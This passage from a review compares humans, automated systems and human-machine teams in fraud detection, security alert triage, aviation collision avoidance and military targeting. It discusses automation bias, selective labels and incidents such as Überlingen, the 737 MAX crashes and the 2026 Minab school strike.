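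Real systems have many analysts, each with a daily limit, and some mistakes are more serious than others. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) train their system with more weight on cases where a mistake would be more serious. The system then assigns all the cases in a batch together, to maximize the total probability of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's limit.

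Such a system needs a large record of each analyst's past decisions, and few public datasets have one. Feedzai's researchers therefore tested the method on simulated analysts. They used one million artificial bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 analysts, who could review up to 20% or 50% of the applications. It counted a false alarm as about one-nineteenth as bad as a missed fraud. By this measure, the model alone had a loss of 918. Adding a mixed team of analysts reduced this to between 746 and 790, depending on how the system shared out the work. When the analysts mostly followed the model's score, the loss was 783 to 905. The team gained less in this case, as one would expect if the analysts and the model made similar mistakes.

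The simplest method did best with the mixed team. It declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next-highest to randomly chosen analysts and approved the rest. Predicting each analyst's errors did not help, possibly because there were too few fraud cases to learn from.

The 2024 study, which used nine simulated analysts, did find a benefit from predicting their errors. The analysts and a second model reviewed only the applications that a first model had flagged. In the main setting, the second model alone had an error score of 4.58 per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1. Dividing the alerts at random between the analysts and the second model lowered the score to 4.0, and using predicted errors to assign them, a method called learning to defer, lowered it to 3.4. The combination of analysts and model also beat the model alone on average in the five other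 settings.

These results show synergy only in a simulation, and its design favours synergy. The researchers required each analyst to do better than a policy of rejecting every alert, which had a cost of 4.79 in the main setting. The second model did only slightly better than that policy, so analysts who met the requirement had a good chance of improving on the model. The simulated analysts in this setting caught about 83% of the fraud they reviewed, whereas the merchant's real analysts caught about half. The tasks and the costs of errors differ between the two groups, but the simulation is still weak evidence of how much real analysts would add.

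Some other assumptions are doubtful too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating an analyst's accuracy as constant, although people get tired. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that assigning each case to either the model or the analyst can be a mistake if each has different information. For example, the analyst may know that a customer has just moved house, while the model has detected an unusual device, and judging the case may require both facts.

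### False alarms in security operations centres

The best-known figure for false alarms in security comes from the title of Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* (2022). They surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, and other answers varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

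Many of these "false" alarms are technically correct. Analysts call them benign triggers, because the activity matches the tool's rule but is legitimate. One detection tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java that the companies knew they had. Another alarm, meant to catch the database command "drop table", went off whenever a shop sold a folding table. A better detector would prevent the folding-table alarms, but preventing the Java alarms requires knowing what each organisation has chosen to tolerate.

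In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one SOC over four years. The centre's records contained 227 reports of successful attacks over two decades. Even if all 227 had happened in those four years, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each one. An analyst who opens an alert will therefore rarely find a successful attack. The ratio is not quite a false alarm rate, because one attack can set off many alerts and many others come from real but unsuccessful attempts.

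Large numbers of useless alerts cause alert fatigue, in which analysts respond more slowly or stop taking alerts seriously. In a Vectra survey reported in Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, 62% of alerts went unread or unanswered and 81% of staff spent at least two hours a day sorting through them. Vectra sells detection tools and has an interest in making the problem look large, but people interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues also described overwhelming numbers of alarms. Some managers judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts who work for outside clients can have the opposite incentive, and some said they pass on anything suspicious for fear of appearing incompetent.

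Analysts can do serious harm by dismissing a real alert. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, in which a new system detected malware designed to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Many SOCs do the same, because an automatic response to a false alarm can shut down legitimate business.

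This override was harmful, and the system acting alone might well have prevented the theft. But it is a single memorable case, like the F-15E crew's last-second decision to steer their weapon away from a church.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this tradeoff with assumed figures, not measurements. A detection system finds 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless events. If analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks reviewed every alert, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.7%, but the detection rate would also fall, to 88.5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the analysts would dismiss 99 that the system had found.

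In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own center. The employees were correct about 83% of the time but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The figure is only a rough guide because the study had so few participants, and it does not distinguish missed attacks from unnecessary escalations.

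### Language models that triage alerts

Since 2025, researchers have been building agents based on large language models that investigate alerts much as a junior analyst would. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. One examines the sequence of activity, others query outside systems for evidence, and another weighs the findings and decides. Several of the CORTEX researchers work for Fluency Security, a company in the field, so any advantage they find for the system needs independent confirmation.

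*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent starts with a single alert, searches a working security system for evidence and decides what the alert means. The paper uses it to compare five kinds of agent. Because attacks are already marked in the underlying data, researchers could also give the same alerts to analysts with and without an agent's help, and so compare the performance of humans, AI and teams.

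In fraud detection, *FAA Framework* (2025) tested a language model as a second opinion on a conventional detector. The model investigated 1,500 alerts that the detector was unsure about, out of about half a million transactions in each of two datasets. This raised the detector's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 8.7% to 8.8%. The improvement came from adding one AI to another, and suggests that AI could take over some of the uncertain cases that systems now send to people. It does not show whether analysts would have handled those 1,500 alerts better.

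A system called CyberAlly worked with human analysts in a simulated attack on a port and other infrastructure. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that its sorting of alerts cut false positives from 70% to 35%. The analysts checked its decisions at first and gave it more freedom as they came to trust it, though they still reversed some of its actions, such as unintended blocks. The false-positive figures come from the system's developers. A filter can also reduce false positives while discarding alerts about real attacks, so the reduction can't be judged without the rate of missed attacks.

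According to *REFINE* (2026), Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SOC analysts mainly use language models to help them understand material, and seldom to decide what to do with an alert. A study of agents that reach verdicts alone is therefore weak evidence about the help most analysts were getting.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Companies keep records of millions of decisions, but this field data is hard to use for comparing analysts with models because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a merchant approves a fraudulent order, the real owner of the card usually complains, but a merchant that declines an order may never find out whether it was fraudulent. This is called the selective labels problem, a name that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017).

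In an invented example, an analyst reviews 1,000 orders and declines 200. The model would also have declined 200, but not all the same ones.

| Analyst's decision | Model's decision | Orders | Known frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 720 | 24 |
| Approve | Decline | 80 | 16 |
| Decline | Approve | 80 | Unknown |
| Decline | Decline | 120 | Unknown |

The analyst let 40 frauds through. The model would have let through the 24 that both approved, plus any among the 80 orders that only the analyst declined, for a total between 24 and 104. The model alone would have let through fewer frauds than the analyst if fewer than 16 of those 80 orders were fraudulent, and more if more than 16 were. The company cannot tell from its records which is true, however many orders they contain.

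The analyst may have declined the 80 orders because of something the records leave out, so they may differ from similar-looking orders that the analyst approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge, who may have information about a defendant that an algorithm lacks. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes the same problem in predicting whether defendants will miss their trial, because only those whom a judge releases can miss it.

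Statistical corrections also need every kind of case to have some chance of producing an outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that cases people always reject never appear in the data. If every analyst declines a certain kind of order, a model trained on the remaining orders may never learn why. One proposed remedy is to treat the experts' answer as correct where they consistently agree. That may train a better model, but it is a poor test of whether the model beats the experts, because it counts any error they share as a right answer.

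In a SOC, by contrast, the missing outcomes are those of cases that nobody escalates. Escalating an alert leads to an investigation, which usually shows whether there was an attack. If an analyst closes the alert, or the system never raises one, a successful attack may go unnoticed. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem verification bias. Because of it, the Stockholm screening study could not show how many of the dismissed AI flags were cancers. The same bias makes SOC analysts' dismissals look better than they are, and in fraud detection it hides the harm done by declining honest customers.

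Companies can fill part of the gap by checking some cases at random. *FAA Framework* notes that fraud systems already send a random selection of transactions to analysts regardless of their score. To learn the outcomes of orders that analysts would decline, the merchant would have to approve a random few and accept the losses. Leitão and colleagues suggest a cheaper comparison that doesn't need those outcomes. If the model and the analysts decline the same number of orders, whichever lets through less fraud is better. This works when each decides its own random share of the orders, but past records of analysts' decisions are not enough, as the example shows.

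A SOC could have specialists investigate a random sample of closed alerts, but attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If one closed alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, the specialists would have to investigate about 100,000 alerts to find ten attacks.

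## Automation and pilots in collision and terrain avoidance

Fraud and security analysts often never find out whether they were right, but in aviation, radar and flight recorders store what an automated system did, how the pilots responded and what happened next. Aviation has divided authority between people and machines in several ways. On airliners, a collision avoidance system gives instructions that the pilots have to carry out. On some US fighter jets, a system takes control to stop the aircraft hitting the ground. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software acting on a false reading pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. These systems are conventionally programmed and do not learn from data, but they raise the same question about who should have the final say.

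### Advice that pilots must carry out

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how it works. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the pilots about 48 seconds before that point so that they can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise adjust vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots should respond at once, without asking the controller.

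Because of this coordination, a crew that does the opposite of its advisory may fly towards the other aircraft. This happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert.

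| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
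| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. They would also have missed each other, by about 1,100 feet, if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev followed the controller. The danger arose because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

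The Tupolev crew's harmful override reflected more than poor judgement. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority. According to ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, training guidance from 1997 had already told pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. In January 2001, the crew of a Japanese airliner had also followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS advised a climb. Nine people were seriously injured when the crew dived to avoid another airliner.

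Since November 2003, ICAO has explicitly required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that the controller may not know about the advisory and the other aircraft may be following a matching one. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they have much less discretion over whether to make it.

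Engineers also changed TCAS to account for pilots' mistakes. A version published in 2008 can reverse its advisories in more situations where the aircraft are climbing or descending together. It also uses the instruction "Level off" instead of "Adjust vertical speed", which had led some pilots to manoeuvre the wrong way.

### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, measured pilots' compliance with collision-avoidance advisories in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). They used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, with 1,176 initial advisories lasting at least eight seconds. Their stricter method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The more lenient method also allowed for five seconds of reaction time and the limits of normal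 acceleration.

| Correct responses | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method allowing for reaction time | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Much of the shortfall in compliance seems to come from pilots who accept an advisory but carry it out too weakly, rather than reject it. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* found that, by the second method, another 31.4% of aircraft were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too slowly, and only 1% were moving in the opposite direction. The stricter method put the share moving in the opposite direction at 34%, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overcounts. Compliance with plain climb and descend advisories never exceeded 33% by either method.

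NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, reported that pilots in the United States followed about 65% to 70% of advisories that required a manoeuvre. US guidance let them decline if they had definitely seen the other aircraft. *TCAS RA Survey*, a survey of pilots, found that about 46% of the advisories pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, mostly after the pilots had seen what they took to be the other aircraft. Overriding an unnecessary advisory near an airport may help, but ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, particularly at night. These figures do not show how often pilots were right to decline.

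On some airliners, the autopilot can fly the collision avoidance advisory while the crew monitors it. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents this as a way to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions. A European research programme tested the arrangement, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports that it cut the delay in responding to no more than four seconds.

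This is the closest civil aviation comes to comparing a team with the machine alone, because the advisory is the same and only who or what flies it changes. It is good evidence for automating the manoeuvre, but much weaker evidence on whether pilots should be able to refuse an advisory, since a faster response does not help when the advisory is wrong. Radar data cannot settle that question either. Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, but cases where a poor response greatly reduced it were too rare for firm statistical conclusions.

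Pilots cannot avoid a collision by following TCAS instructions if the system gives none. In January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. US investigators found that the airliner's crew had received a traffic alert about 20 seconds earlier but no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these advisories close to the ground, where a descent could be dangerous.

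### Taking control at the last moment

Fighter pilots can faint in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so much on one task that they don't notice the ground approaching. A pilot who has fainted can't act on advice. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

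The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's position and path with a terrain map. It prompts the pilot when impact is imminent, takes temporary control if the pilot doesn't respond, and then returns control to the pilot (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*). The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

The system has to wait because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. Earlier systems only gave warnings, so they had to leave the pilot time to react. Suppose a diving jet loses 600 feet every second and its pilot needs two seconds to respond. The warning must then come 1,200 feet above the height at which an automatic recovery would have to start. If the pilot already planned to pull up within those 1,200 feet, the warning is a false alarm and adds to the cry-wolf effect. An automatic system can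 wait until a pilot in control of the situation would almost certainly have pulled up, which avoids most conflicts between the pilot and the system.

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one of those pilots, from an allied country, who lost consciousness in an F-16 during training. The system rolled the jet upright and recovered it, whereas a warning alone would almost certainly not have saved an unconscious pilot.

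The Air Force began installing the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-35 in 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

These rescues are strong evidence of augmentation. In each one, the pilot, aircraft and terrain were the same with or without the system, and investigators could judge from the flight path whether a crash was coming. But a count of rescues leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any recoveries it started unnecessarily. AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes would be more convincing alongside crash rates for similar jets with and without it.

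The count cannot be used as evidence of synergy, because Auto GCAS cannot fly a whole mission and there is no AI-alone record to compare. The machine acts alone during the recovery, so its success supports dividing the work, with the machine taking over a narrow task that the pilot has just failed at. It is not evidence that human supervision improves the machine's decisions.

### Software that acted on a false reading

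Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The original version relied on one of the two sensors that measured this angle. When that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected the adjustment.

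A false reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both crews had several ways to resist the system, but all had limits.

| What the pilots could do | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Raised the nose, but did not stop MCAS as it would have stopped automatic nose-down adjustments on earlier 737s |
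| Use the electric trim switches, which also adjust the tail | Interrupted MCAS and reversed its effect, but MCAS could start again |
| Turn off power to the tail's electric motor | Stopped MCAS, but left the pilots to adjust the tail with a hand wheel |

Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The Ethiopian crew turned off power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored power so they could use the electric switches, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

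The right to override an automated system is therefore of little use if people don't know what it is doing or can't overcome its effects in time. In 2003, Patriot air defence crews also had the authority to reject wrong identifications, but very little time to do so.

The crashes do not show that the pilots did worse than the machine would have alone, because MCAS, acting on a false reading, would have kept pushing the nose down if nobody had intervened. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, adjusted it by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

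That was a helpful override, but the captain left the use of the switches out of the maintenance report, and few people would have heard of it if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. Successful human rescues often go largely unrecorded because a flight that lands normally may not be investigated. The Air Force, by contrast, counts the pilots that Auto GCAS saves. Accident records can therefore make people look worse than they are. Stories such as the F-15E crew's last-second change of target can make them look better. Neither source includes every occasion when a person could have helped or done harm.

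Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed the automation and increased pilots' ability to counteract it. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It makes only one adjustment for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome that adjustment by pulling back on the column. Because Boeing made these changes together, the aircraft's later record cannot show how much each contributes to safety.

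### Automation bias in the simulator

Experiments can fill part of this gap because researchers know in advance when the machine will be wrong. The best-known one is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when they needed to act. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

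The aid gave the right prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the average results. The table shows how many events people handled correctly; the figures for wrong prompts are calculated from the others.

| What the aid did | Events | People with the aid | People without it |
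|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People make an omission error when they miss something because the automation did not report it, and a commission error when they follow automation that is wrong. People with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while people without it missed 3% of those events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts.

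Across all 100 events in the study, people with the aid did better than people without it, which is augmentation. The study's abstract emphasises that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today covered the research under the headline *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

The experiment also allows a comparison with the machine alone, although the researchers did not present it that way. A program that carried out the aid's prompts would have scored 88, almost the same as the 88.7 for people using the aid. People correctly handled 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but mishandled 5.0 of the 88 on which it was right. If they had carried out every correct prompt and handled the other events as well as people without the aid did, they would have scored nearly 100. That figure is slightly too high, since any response to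 an unreported event counted as noticing it. Even so, the team achieved almost none of the synergy that was possible.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals, perhaps partly because the "copilots" also had arithmetic to do. Neither displaying "Verify" with each prompt nor telling people they must check every prompt made a difference. Training that explained both types of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. This is plausible, because people can check a wrong prompt but have no reason to look when a prompt is missing.

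People may follow a computer's wrong prompts because they don't check the other instruments, or because they check them but trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an emergency in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. The students were told how reliable each source was, as a percentage. They usually chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer, which suggests that the main problem is failing to check. But comparing two percentages is much easier than noticing a conflict between instruments while flying.

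Professional pilots make these errors too. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers' attempts to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect on performance, so assigning responsibility to a person may not make them more careful. Some pilots also remembered seeing signals that confirmed the automation's output when no such signals had appeared. An operator's sincere statement that they checked before acting is therefore weak evidence that they did.

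## Studies and incidents from military target identification

Armed forces publish far less about people working with automation than airlines or hospitals do. None of the experiments and tests described here compared the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same targets. The best-known incidents show how a human-machine team can fail, but not how often.

### Friend or enemy aircraft in ten seconds

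In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

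Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. But this measure includes changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, so it does not show which group made the best use of the advice.

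The participants also had little basis for judging the advice. In practice rounds with no time limit and no hidden features, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. They resembled the people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews in this respect, but trained soldiers might behave differently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only the five easier aircraft and only rounds in which the AI gave the advice.

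| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing 8.5% of their answers when told it was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public changed about 12% and 11% in the same two cases.

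Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as showing that cadets reject good advice about as often as the public does. That is doubtful, because the figure seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, so these cadets would have counted as rejecting it. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the first answer, but its 516 cadet rounds are almost exactly the number expected if it included all the AI's advice on the easier aircraft. About half of that advice was right, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% right in practice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about under-reliance among soldiers.

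The result for wrong advice is better supported, and it held after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but the cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and they took part three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

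Neither experiment can show synergy. The advice came from a script written to be right about half the time, so the "AI alone" would have scored about 50%. Participants also could not revise an answer when the aid was silent, so the experiments could not test for omission errors. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which shows how little research exists.

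### Accuracy and speed figures for Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven and is the US military's main AI-supported targeting software. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how the technology worked in a 2020 exercise. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After the soldiers approved the target, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

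The most specific accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts identified 84%, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the comparison came from tests, that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training images showed mostly desert.

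Other reports also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

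The published figures from the Maven tests cover the AI alone and the human alone, but not the two as a team. If their mistakes were unrelated, only the analyst would be right on about 34 of every 100 objects, and only Maven on about 10. Analysts who used Maven as an adviser could then in principle reach 94% accuracy, compared with 84% on their own. To improve on 84% at all, their rate of switching to Maven's answer would have to be more than 3.5 times as high when only Maven was right as when only they were right.

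Analysts who see only Maven's proposals could do worse than analysts working alone. If 60% is the share of targets that Maven finds, they cannot find more than 60%, however well they judge the proposals. But analysts working alone could never search as many images in the same time. The percentages don't show how many false targets Maven proposed, which matters most for civilians.

These figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved since, so they may not describe the system the United States used in Iran in 2026. The drop in unfamiliar conditions fits Scharre's argument that people are most useful in those conditions. But analysts also see less in bad weather, and the comparison doesn't include a figure for their performance in it.

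The speed figures are more impressive. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month. The first report compares Maven's users with people using older tools, and the second gives counts with no comparison. Neither shows how many of the targets were correct.

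| Evidence | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | First answers | No, scripted advice | Final answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | First answers | No, scripted advice | Final answers |
| Maven accuracy tests | 84% | 60% | Not reported |
| Maven staffing comparison | Targeting cell in 2003 | No | About 20 people with Maven |

### Patriot crews and other air defence incidents

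The Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects in the sky and classifies them for its crew. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains that the operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the classification. They fired, killing the aircraft's two crew members. Drawing on the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, Coco gives a lack of proper training as one reason the operators trusted the system.

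Horowitz and Kahn count two Patriot accidents that year, which killed three people. They blame a chain of human and machine failures, including errors in the automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so an operator who accepted the classification was doing roughly what the organisation had encouraged. The accidents are therefore a poor measure of how people behave when they are free to question a machine.

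The first accident has become a standard example of automation bias, but in other incidents people rejected a system's output. Coco also describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a warning of an American missile attack in 1983. Kahn and colleagues describe the US warship Vincennes, whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

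| Incident | What the system indicated | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet early warning, 1983 | Missile attack (wrong) | Rejected it | No retaliation |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Civilian airliner (right) | Rejected it and fired | 290 deaths |
| Patriot, March 2003 | Enemy missile (wrong) | Accepted it and fired | 2 deaths |

Petrov's override was helpful, and the Vincennes crew's was harmful. The Patriot crew missed a chance for a helpful override, but a Patriot firing automatically on the same classification would also have destroyed the aircraft.

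### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had since gained public entrances and a painted sports field.

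After 120 days, the US government had neither accepted blame for the Iran school strike nor released the results of its investigation (Associated Press, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had yet to release them. Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials and leaked conclusions.

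Early accounts mostly attributed the error to people. In March, officials told The New York Times that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which labelled the school as a military target. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account from former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information.

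Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed the strike on outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final decision. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault.

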